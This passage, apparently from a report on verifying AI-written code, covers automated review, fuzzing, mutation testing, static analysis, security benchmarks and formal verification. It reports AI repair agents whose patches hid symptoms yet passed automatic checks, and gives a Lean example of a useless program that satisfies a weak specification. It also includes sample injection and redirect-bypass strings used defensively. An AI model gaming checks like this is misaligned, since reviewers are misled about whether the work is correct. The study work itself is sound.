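Meta responded with RADAR, which approves low-risk changes without human review. Changes from AI agents must come from an approved source. For one major group of agent tasks, the source must have had no production incidents in the past 60 days and few reversed changes. A statistical model then estimates the risk of each change, and a language model checks the code for problems such as logic errors or security flaws. Any change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%).

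Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These rates are weak evidence that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it selects changes that are already likely to be safe. To test that, Meta would have to randomly assign similar changes to RADAR or human reviewers. The risk model also misses many changes that cause incidents. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches only 60% of them.

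Automating a fixed share of reviews would only delay the growth in human work. Suppose people review every change at first and changes per developer keep growing by 51% a year. To keep the number of human reviews per developer constant, automation would have to handle 34% of changes after one year, 56% after two and 71% after three. Unless most of the new changes are low-risk, the system would have to approve riskier work each year. Meta has already relaxed one of RADAR's limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. These percentages also assume that each review takes the same time, which is optimistic if changes keep getting longer.

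## Property-based testing, fuzzing and mutation testing

Selecting and batching tests reduces the computation needed to run a suite, but the suite still contains only the cases someone thought of. Property-based testing and fuzzing generate cases automatically. Mutation testing generates small faults in the code to check whether a suite would catch them.

### Property-based testing

A property is a rule that should hold for every valid input. A programmer states the rule and the kind of input it applies to, and the tool generates random inputs, runs the code and checks the rule each time. If an input breaks the rule, the tool *shrinks* it by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail, until it can't simplify further.

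Suppose a program saves a list of tags as one line of text, with commas between them. Reading the line back should return the original list:

```python
def encode(tags):
    return ",".join(tags)

def decode(line):
    return line.split(",")

@given(lists(text()))
def test_round_trip(tags):
    assert decode(encode(tags)) == tags
```

The `@given` line tells Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, to generate lists of arbitrary text. The first failure might be a list of a dozen strange strings. Hypothesis then shrinks it to the empty list, which comes back as a list with one empty tag. The rule also fails for a tag containing a comma, which comes back as two tags. Nobody had to think of either case or work out an expected answer.

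Random inputs can miss rare faults. A run of 100 inputs misses a fault that affects one input in 10,000 about 99% of the time. Code can also satisfy a rule and still be wrong. For example, the round-trip test would pass if both functions returned their input unchanged.

Whether a tool finds a fault depends heavily on the rule it tests. The refund function that counted 30 days from the order instead of from delivery satisfies the rule that a refund due on one day is also due on any earlier day, but it breaks the rule that, for a fixed delivery date, changing the order date must not change the answer. A tool testing the second rule would expose the fault almost immediately, but an agent that had misread the refund policy would have no reason to write that rule.

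### An agent that writes properties

Programmers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests partly because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to find them. The agent reads a Python module and its documentation, looks for explicitly stated properties, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the test or the code is wrong, then rewrites the test or files a bug report.

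The researchers ran it on 933 modules from 100 popular packages. It produced 984 reports for $5,474 in model fees, or $5.56 each. The model then scored its own reports, and two of the researchers reviewed a random 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With only 50 reports reviewed, the true share of valid bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. The share among all 984 is probably lower than in the sample, because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring 20%.

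Maaz and colleagues estimate that each valid bug costs $9.93 to find. By the same arithmetic, a bug worth reporting costs about $17, but neither figure includes human time. A person who took ten minutes to judge each report would need about half an hour to find one bug worth reporting. The judgments are also difficult. Before the two reviewers discussed their ratings, their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

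Ranking the reports saves much of this time. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. But judging by the random sample, a team that read only those 21 would probably miss well over a hundred other bugs worth reporting.

One of the confirmed bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution that has no negative values. The agent also reported that a date library's Easter function returned dates that weren't Sundays. The maintainers replied that differences between calendars made this the intended behavior, though they agreed it was confusing. The agent had a sensible rule and a real counterexample, but someone who knew the library's purpose still had to decide whether the behavior was a bug.

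### Fuzzing

A fuzzer needs even less from the programmer. The most common type, a greybox fuzzer, starts with a few sample inputs, picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it to change again later.

Keeping these inputs can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program reads a file only if its first four bytes have particular values, and checks them one at a time. A fuzzer that generates files at random would need about four billion tries to get past the check. When a file gets one byte right and reaches the next comparison, a greybox fuzzer keeps that file and works on the next byte, so it needs only a few thousand tries.

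In fuzzing, the usual test oracle is a crash. Programmers often add a *sanitizer*, which makes the program stop when it does something dangerous, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. The refund function returns the wrong answer without crashing or triggering a sanitizer, so a fuzzer could run it for a year without reporting the bug. Programmers can add their own checks that stop the program when it breaks a rule, but they then have to write properties, as in property-based testing.

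Each additional fault also takes more computing power to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing nearly 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same faults. But the number of machines needed to find new faults in the same amount of time grew exponentially with the number of new faults. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the times in their data and assumed no coordination overhead, so the real number of machines needed would be somewhat higher.

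A simple model helps to explain this. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input exposes fault i. After n inputs, the expected number of faults found is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a fault, finding that fault takes about a million inputs. If about as many faults have a chance of one in two million, and as many again have a chance of one in four million, each doubling of the number of inputs finds roughly the same number of new faults. This model describes fuzzers that don't learn from coverage, but Böhme and Falk observed a similar pattern in greybox fuzzers, which do.

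Their result allows a rough estimate of how fuzzing time grows with program size, which they did not study. Suppose that one machine-day of fuzzing leaves eight faults in a program and that each further doubling of the time finds one more. Getting down to one fault takes seven doublings, or 128 machine-days. A program ten times as large, with the same mix of faults, has 80 left after ten machine-days, and each doubling finds ten. Getting down to one fault takes about 2,400 machine-days, nearly 19 times as many. If the owner accepts ten remaining faults in the larger program, fuzzing takes 1,280 machine-days, which is proportional to size.

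So the steep growth in fuzzing effort comes from looking for ever rarer faults. A larger program alone does not require exponentially more fuzzing, but a team with a fixed tolerance for escaped faults has to look for rarer ones as its programs grow. The estimate also assumes, optimistically, that a fuzzer can reach every part of the large program as easily as it reached the small one.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

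Language models can make some of these rare faults much easier to find. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until August 2025, tested systems that combined language models with fuzzing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real C and Java projects. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

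The organizers had planted 63 flaws. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch that removed it and kept the program working. Systems could also earn points by judging warnings from static analyzers and by linking findings about the same flaw. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. These totals combine all seven systems, so anyone using just one should expect lower figures. The teams also found 18 real flaws. DARPA then offered prizes for further work on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026.

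DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this covers any successful submission, including a triggering input or a judgment on a warning, so it is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The presentation also gives total spending of $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successful submissions. Only 63 flaws were planted, so many submissions must have concerned the same flaw. Dividing the total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. This is probably too high for a single system, because seven teams were paying to search for the same flaws.

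To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws under favourable conditions. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often must follow stricter formats. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. The researchers credit this mainly to language models, which could read the code and construct inputs that met its requirements, such as correctly compressed data. In the model above, constructing such inputs raises pᵢ for faults that random changes would almost never reach.

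Repairs were harder to verify than flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws and their triggering inputs to two simple coding agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers automatically checked whether each patched program built, no longer crashed on the known input and passed its functional tests. Two reviewers then examined the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%).

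Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could repeat. Others changed the program's behaviour; one made an image library produce the wrong colours at edges. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the same automatic checks would still miss any they did make.

The agents cost about $341 in model fees, and the manual review took two person-weeks. At $60 an hour and 40 hours a week, the review would cost $4,800, about 14 times as much as generating the patches.

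### Mutation testing

A mutation testing tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change such as a swapped operator or a deleted statement. It then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails.

This function charges a late fee of 2 per day, up to a cap:

```python
def late_fee(days, cap):
    fee = days * 2
    if fee > cap:
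        fee = cap
    return fee

def test_late_fee():
    assert late_fee(3, 10) > 0
    assert late_fee(9, 10) > 0
```

The test runs every line and takes both paths through the `if`, so coverage is 100%. It does much worse on six mutants. The last column shows the results if the programmer replaces the two assertions with checks for the exact answers, `== 6` and `== 10`.

| Change to the function | Original test | Test with exact answers |
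|---|---|---|
| `days * 2` becomes `days + 2` | Missed | Detected |
| `days * 2` becomes `days - 2` | Missed | Detected |
| `fee > cap` becomes `fee < cap` | Missed | Detected |
| Delete `fee = cap` | Missed | Detected |
| Delete `fee = days * 2` | Detected | Detected |
| `fee > cap` becomes `fee >= cap` | No change in behaviour | No change in behaviour |

No test could detect the last mutant. If the fee equals the cap, setting it to the cap changes nothing. Such mutants are called *equivalent*, and the mutation score leaves them out:

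$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{detected mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The original test scores 1/5, or 20%, and the stricter test scores 5/5. In practice, nobody knows exactly how many mutants are equivalent, because no program can decide this in every case. People can waste time trying to write tests for equivalent mutants, which no test can detect.

A perfect mutation score does not show that the program is correct. If the fee should have been 3 per day, the stricter test would still detect all five mutants while enforcing the wrong fee. Mutation testing also can't reveal a missing feature, because there is no code to change.

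### Mutants at Google and Meta

The computation needed to run every test on every mutant grows quadratically, as it does for running every test on every change. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason Google, with about two billion lines of code, never computes an overall mutation score. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) adds that developers would find such a score hard to act on.

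Google instead creates mutants only in lines that an engineer has just changed and that existing tests cover, with at most one mutant per line. Some undetected mutants appear as comments in code review, where the engineer can respond by adding a test.

At first, Google engineers considered 85% of the reported mutants unproductive. One such mutant changes the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect this, but it would only make the code harder to change later. Google wrote more than a hundred rules to skip code such as log messages, and the productive share rose to 89%. These ratings may not be representative, because engineers gave explicit feedback on only about 3% of the mutants they saw. Google also limits mutants to an average of seven per changed file so that a small change doesn't overwhelm engineers, but the total allowed still rises with the number of files.

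Meta uses language models to write both the mutants and the tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. A model creates a mutant by writing a similar fault into a class (a unit of code), and the system checks that the existing tests miss it. A model is also prompted to judge whether the mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original code. The model then writes a test that must pass on the original code and fail on the mutant.

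The system processed 10,795 classes and produced 571 tests. Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so a team selecting tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 tests and accepted 73%, although they rated only 36% as relevant to privacy.

The equivalence check initially found only 47% of equivalent mutants. Many of the ones it missed differed from the original only in an added comment describing a bug that wasn't there. Automatically removing added comments and identical copies raised the detection rate to 96%. Equivalent mutants waste computing time but never reach engineers, because no test can fail on them.

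Only about 12% of the mutants that Meta's system classified as non-equivalent led to a new test. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of small programming exercises. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Meta's system worked only on faults that existing tests had missed, but they suggest that success on short exercises is weak evidence of success on large codebases.

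Every test from Meta's system has to pass on the current code, so the tests may protect a mistake that is already there.

### Where the human work goes

Fuzzing reduces human work per unit of code more than the other methods do. It needs no description of correct output, and each crash comes with an input that reproduces it. Someone still has to write a *harness*, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code. The AI Cyber Challenge supplied the harnesses. Most of the remaining work is deciding whether a repair is right, which took far more human time than anything else in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

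Mutation testing in code review adds work for engineers in the hope of preventing faults later. Automatic test generation does most of the test writing, but engineers still have to review the tests. At an assumed five minutes per test, Meta's engineers could review all 571 tests in about 48 hours, or 16 seconds for each class the system examined. That is little time per class, but the tests cover only privacy faults, and each further concern would need its own tests.

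With property-based testing, human work depends on the number of rules the software must follow rather than the number of lines of code. A compiler can grow tenfold without lengthening the property that optimized and unoptimized programs give the same output. But an online shop grows mostly by adding rules about refunds, discounts and taxes, and each rule needs its own properties. If an agent writes those properties, a person still has to check that they match what the shop intended or sort through the failures when they don't.

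## Static analysis and security flaws in AI-written code

Tests and fuzzers run a program, so they can reveal only faults that their inputs trigger. A static analyzer works from the program's text and needs no inputs. This makes it useful for finding security flaws, which often stay hidden until an attacker sends input that no ordinary user would.

### How an analyzer finds a flaw

The simplest analyzers match patterns. Bandit, a security checker for Python, converts code into a tree of its structure, then runs small checks on the tree. One check reports calls to `eval`, a function that runs whatever text it receives as code. Semgrep, another widely used analyzer, applies rules that resemble the code they match, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains. Matching is fast, but a pattern alone can't show whether the text passed to `eval` came from an attacker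 or the programmer.

Data tracking can. Its rules list *sources*, where untrusted data enters the program, and *sinks*, where that data could do damage. They also list operations that make data safe. The analyzer reports any path from a source to a sink that skips those operations. This function shows a customer's order in an online shop:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<order_id>")
def show_order(order_id):
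    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The analyzer marks `order_id` as untrusted because it comes from the web address. The next line joins it to other text, so `query` becomes untrusted too. The last line passes `query` to `db.execute`, which is a sink because the database runs any command it receives. No earlier step made the data safe, so the analyzer reports an injection flaw. The report is correct, because an attacker who enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an order number creates a condition that is always true, and the database returns every customer's orders.

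The standard repair is to send the order number separately from the command:

```python
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
```

The database now treats the number only as a value to look up, and the warning disappears. But anyone can still change the number in the address and read a stranger's order, because the function never checks who is asking. Data tracking can't detect this flaw, because the data reaches the database safely and the tool has no rule about who may read an order. Similar code would be correct in a library catalogue, where anyone may look up any book.

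A programmer could write a rule for this shop requiring every function that reads an order to compare the order's owner with the current user. The analyzer could then apply the rule to any amount of code. But the rule is part of the specification, and someone has to know that the shop needs it.

A third method approximates all the values a variable could have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The driver copies a requested number of items into a 16-slot array, after rejecting any number above 16. However, the number is a 64-bit value that can be negative, and the driver then stores it in a 32-bit variable, which keeps only part of it. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, so the driver writes past the end of the array. An analyzer that tracks the full range of values finds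 that any 32-bit number is possible after the conversion, and raises an alarm. A language model and human reviewers had overlooked this bug.

Approximation also causes false alarms. If x is between 0 and 10, an analyzer that keeps only ranges calculates that x − x is between −10 and 10, although it is always 0. The analyzer would warn that `1 / (x - x + 1)` might divide by zero, even though the divisor is always 1. More precise methods track how values relate to each other, but need much more computation. Li and colleagues consider precise analysis of the entire Linux kernel impractical.

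### Rice's theorem

No amount of engineering can remove all of these errors. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

No analyzer can always tell whether a program will ever run an injected database command. For any program P that doesn't use a database, we can build a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, runs an injected command. The second program has the flaw exactly when P finishes, so an analyzer that could always detect the flaw could also decide whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

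For some programs, a general analyzer must miss a fault, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. A *sound* analyzer never misses a fault of the kind it looks for, so it must sometimes raise a false alarm or give no answer. *AI-Driven Tools in Modern Software Quality Assurance* (2025) states that, in practice, unsound tools miss defects and sound ones raise so many false alarms that engineers stop trusting them.

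The theorem sets no minimum error rate for analyzers on the programs people write. An analyzer could be right about nearly all of them, and a formal proof can rule out a whole class of faults in a particular program. Measurements are therefore needed to show how much checking analyzers can take over.

### How often AI-written code is insecure

The best-known early measurement dates from 2021. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (Gama, 2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in around 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed in security-relevant scenarios. At the time, Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed, whereas current agents can run and revise their work.

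Newer benchmarks run attacks against the finished program. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) tests models on writing the server side of 28 web applications in 14 programming frameworks. It runs functional tests and then tries *exploits*, such as sending an injected database command. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a real flaw, but the method misses flaws that nobody wrote an exploit for. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs 62% of the time. Averaged across models, exploits succeeded against around half of the correct programs.

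In *AutoBaxBuilder*, Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 40 new applications like those in BaxBench, with tests and exploits. On BaxBench's own tasks, the model-written exploits flagged more than twice as many insecure programs as the original exploits did. A manual audit of 71 exploits found only one that was unsound. A published flaw rate therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone attacked the code.

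In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 features in real Python projects. In one task, an agent wrote a password check that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The check worked, but the difference in response time could help an attacker learn which usernames exist.

| Benchmark and model | Correct | Correct and secure | Insecure share of correct programs |
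|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New applications by von Arx and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| Real Python projects, Claude 4 Sonnet with the SWE-agent framework | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |

The last row shows that passing functional tests is weak evidence that code is secure. When Zhao and colleagues told the agents which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose only to 15.1%. The row doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people. The researchers chose features that a human programmer had first implemented with a vulnerability, so the original human versions would all have failed.

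These models are from 2025, but a small, more recent run also found many flaws. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that, without any security reminder, 26 of 28 BaxBench programs worked, but 9 of those 26 were vulnerable to the exploits.

Von Arx and colleagues' results also give some evidence about task size. As applications grew from one endpoint (an address that accepts requests) to an average of five, the share of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code that was correct stayed about the same, at 81% and 83%, but the share that was both correct and secure fell from 36% to 25%. The trend was uneven, since this second share was 40% for medium-sized applications, and the smallest and largest groups had only ten applications each. The larger applications were also tested against exploits for more types of flaw.

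About 30% of the correct large programs were secure, but fewer than 2% would have been if each endpoint had carried the same independent risk. Security flaws may therefore accumulate much more slowly than they would under that assumption, perhaps because a model that handles one endpoint safely tends to handle the others safely too.

### Flaws that spread

The safety of existing code also affects what agents write. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to rewrite a missing piece of code where a memory flaw had once occurred. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version of the task but not in the other.

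On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers picked places where a memory flaw was possible and similar code existed, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary work. In a separate experiment with web applications, insecure neighbouring programs that the agent didn't need for the task reduced the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 points.

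Telling agents not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks but didn't close it. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem.

An agent may not make a constant number of faults per hour of work, because if one flaw escapes early in a long task, the agent may copy it into later parts. Copying can also help, since secure neighbouring programs raised the share of web applications that were both correct and secure by 4.4 percentage points on average. An early check may therefore prevent several later flaws.

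### Field studies and comparisons with people

Flaw rates look much lower in public code. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used CodeQL, GitHub's code analyzer, to check 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. CodeQL found no recognized type of weakness in 87.9% of them, but it misses many flaws, so those files aren't necessarily secure. The paper also reports that 39% of the files collected involved using AI for documentation, where security flaws are less likely.

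Counts of warnings can also overstate risk. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, one Semgrep rule produced 33% of the security findings. The rule flags build scripts that refer to outside software by a version label, which the software's owner could later move to different code. This risk is real but much less direct than that of an injection flaw.

Vendor figures warrant particular caution. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. The same figure appears in a 2025 report by Veracode, which sells security testing. Because the figure is based on tasks Veracode chose, it is weak evidence of how much code in ordinary projects is insecure.

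Few studies compare human and AI code directly, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes, and their results conflict. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI code. Earlier work by Asare and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), found that AI code was not demonstrably less secure than human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab themselves found that code from agents under human supervision tends to remain unmodified longer than human code, but this is only indirect evidence of quality.

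*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) shows that the choice of checker can change whether AI or human code looks safer. It compared C++ programs written by people with programs written by three families of open models. The analyzer Cppcheck flagged 33–46% of the AI programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones. Another analyzer, clang-tidy, flagged at most about a third of the AI programs but 59.2% of the human ones. When the programs ran with sanitizers, however, the AI programs triggered memory and similar errors 3.6 times as often as the human ones. A team that relied on the two analyzers would have concluded that the AI code was at least as safe as the human code.

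### What analyzers detect in AI-written code

Measuring how well a tool detects flaws requires knowing which programs are actually insecure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers examined 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They checked each sample for one type of flaw and found it in 39% (about 421 samples). The researchers then compared these judgments with the results of CodeQL and Semgrep.

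The table converts their percentages into approximate counts. The last row follows by arithmetic from the others.

| When to raise an alarm | Flaws found | Detection rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL reports a flaw | 143 | 34% | 71 | 67% |
| Semgrep reports a flaw | 227 | 54% | 210 | 52% |
| Both report a flaw | 126 | 30% | 40 | 76% |
| Either reports a flaw | 244 | 58% | 241 | 50% |

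Adding CodeQL to Semgrep finds about 17 more flaws and adds about 31 false alarms. Requiring both tools to agree removes four-fifths of Semgrep's false alarms, but also loses nearly half of the flaws it finds. (The counts fit the share of samples that each tool flagged, but not the paper's figures for how often each tool agreed with the reviewers, so they are only a rough guide.)

Even together, the tools missed about 42% of the flaws. One missed flaw was in code meant to redirect users only to pages on example.com. The code checked the address against a pattern, but an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` could pass. A browser treats the part before the @ as a username and opens evil.com. Recognizing that the check was inadequate required knowing how browsers read addresses.

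A second analyzer helps only if its rules cover different flaws. In *SecDrift* (2026), another study of AI-written Python, Bandit flagged 515 samples, and Semgrep flagged none that Bandit had missed.

Detection may be worse in real projects than in short samples. *SastBench* (2026) cites research in which analyzers were good at finding artificially inserted vulnerabilities but poor at finding real ones. The design of a comparison can also favour one tool. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk's analyzer scores 100% for every type of flaw because its findings define the correct answers.

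### Using language models to filter alarms

Language models can judge many alarms that people would otherwise have to inspect. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested this on software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where inspecting an alarm by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. Combinations of static analysis and language models removed 94–98% of false alarms while keeping most of the real ones.

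Dismissing a warning is riskier than confirming one, because a model can confirm a bug with a single input that triggers it, but a dismissal is correct only if no input can. Li and colleagues tested several filters on 200 warnings from Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

An alternative called EVIDENT has the model write a small program that sets up the conditions around the code that triggered a warning. A sound analyzer then examines that program precisely, and EVIDENT discards the warning only if the analyzer can rule out the error.

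The model could still hide a bug by setting up the wrong conditions, such as assuming that the number requested in the audio driver is always between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore lets numbers that could affect the warning take any possible value, and checks that the small program follows the path in the original warning. These steps catch common mistakes, but they don't prove that the small program preserves every way of triggering the bug.

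EVIDENT removed 78 to 102 of the false alarms (48.8–63.8%), depending on which of four models it used, and discarded none of the 40 real bugs with any of them. Because the sample of bugs was so small, EVIDENT could still wrongly discard up to about 7% of real bugs. With GPT-5.5, 98 warnings remained for people to inspect, and 41% of them were real bugs, up from 20% before filtering.

The filters that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than EVIDENT because they removed more false alarms. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a filter that discarded every warning would miss every bug and still classify 160 of the 200 warnings correctly. That is 80% accuracy, higher than any of these systems achieved.

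Models can also help write an analyzer's rules. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a system in which a language model decides which functions in a project are sources or sinks, using about 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per decision. This could extend data tracking to functions that standard rules don't cover. The evidence for filtering is much stronger than the evidence on how many more real flaws such rules find. A model could also draft the shop's rule about who may read an order, but someone would still have to confirm that it matches the shop's policy.

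### Sorting time on longer tasks

If an analyzer raises a fixed number of alarms per thousand lines, the time spent sorting them grows with the amount of code. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for each hour of skilled human work, the analyzer raises five alarms per thousand lines, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to inspect. Suppose also that 20% of alarms are real, as in the Android sample.

| Task length | Lines | Alarms | Sorting time | Sorting time if a filter removes 95% of false alarms |
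|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1,600 | 8 | 2 hours | 29 minutes |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | 80 | 20 hours | 4.8 hours |

The filter removes about three-quarters of the work at both lengths, but the remaining work grows tenfold. To keep sorting time constant, the share of real alarms would have to rise in proportion to task length. That share can't exceed 100%, so an analyzer that starts at 20% can offset at most a fivefold increase in task length. The filter in the table already raises the share to 83%, so better filtering could reduce the work only a little further.

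Beyond that point, the amount of human work stays flat only if the generator introduces fewer flaws per hour or an agent handles the real alarms without human help. An agent can repair a flaw and rerun the analyzer, but the repair can be wrong even if the warning disappears. In the repair experiment on flaws from DARPA's competition, reviewers rejected many patches that had passed automatic checks.

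Flaws that the analyzer misses take no sorting time, so they don't appear in the table. If a 160-hour task contained ten flaws and two analyzers together detected 58% of them, the rate in Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, about four would go undetected even if people sorted every alarm correctly.

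## Formal verification

A static analyzer has to determine without help whether a program has a flaw, and for some programs no general analyzer can. Formal verification avoids this limit by requiring the program's author to supply a proof. The checker then only has to decide whether each step is valid, which is mechanical.

Formal verification has three parts: a specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The specification states in logic what must be true of the program. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, a unit test checks specific values, such as whether f(3) equals 5, while a formal specification covers every valid input. A small proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic.

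Formal verification is the best argument that verification cost can stay flat. The checker accepts only valid steps, so a proof that passes can be trusted even if it runs to a million lines and its author was careless or dishonest. A person has to read the specification and trust the checker, but nobody has to read the proof or the program. The extra time needed to check a longer proof is computing time. The 160-hour task in the earlier illustration required checks that catch 99.875% of faults, whereas a valid proof rules out every violation of the specification, however long the task is.

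The checker could have faults, so one precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers that different people wrote. Lean, a programming language and proof system that many of the projects below use, now has a public benchmark of independent checkers. Lean also lets people mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry` or add unproved assumptions. Anyone accepting a proof has to check for both, and a program can do that check too.

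### A valid proof about a useless program

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. This is a complete answer in Lean:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Int) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so the proof takes one step and Lean accepts it.

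The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. A clause that only requires every number in each list to appear in the other would still let the function turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The clause also has to count repeats. In Lean, it is written `(sort xs).Perm xs`, which means that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

Together, the two clauses determine the right output for every list of numbers. They stay the same whether the function is ten lines long or a thousand lines of heavily optimized code, so reading the specification takes the same effort in both cases. But the clauses don't fully determine the output for a list of customers sorted by surname, because two customers called Smith could appear in either order. If the shop wants the older account first, someone has to add that to the specification.

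### What seL4 and CompCert showed

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labour of writing proofs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that has full control of the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof, or nearly 27 lines of proof per line of code.

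Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about six hours per verified line. Some of this time went into research and new tools, so a second, similar project would probably take less. Still, verification with hand-written proofs took far more work than ordinary review, and few projects could justify that.

*seL4* states that the original proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. A faulty compiler could therefore have turned verified C into a program that misbehaved. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the machine instructions correctly implement the C code. An advocate of the project writes on the blog microkerneldude that this removes the risk from a buggy or compromised compiler. The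 hardware is still assumed to be correct.

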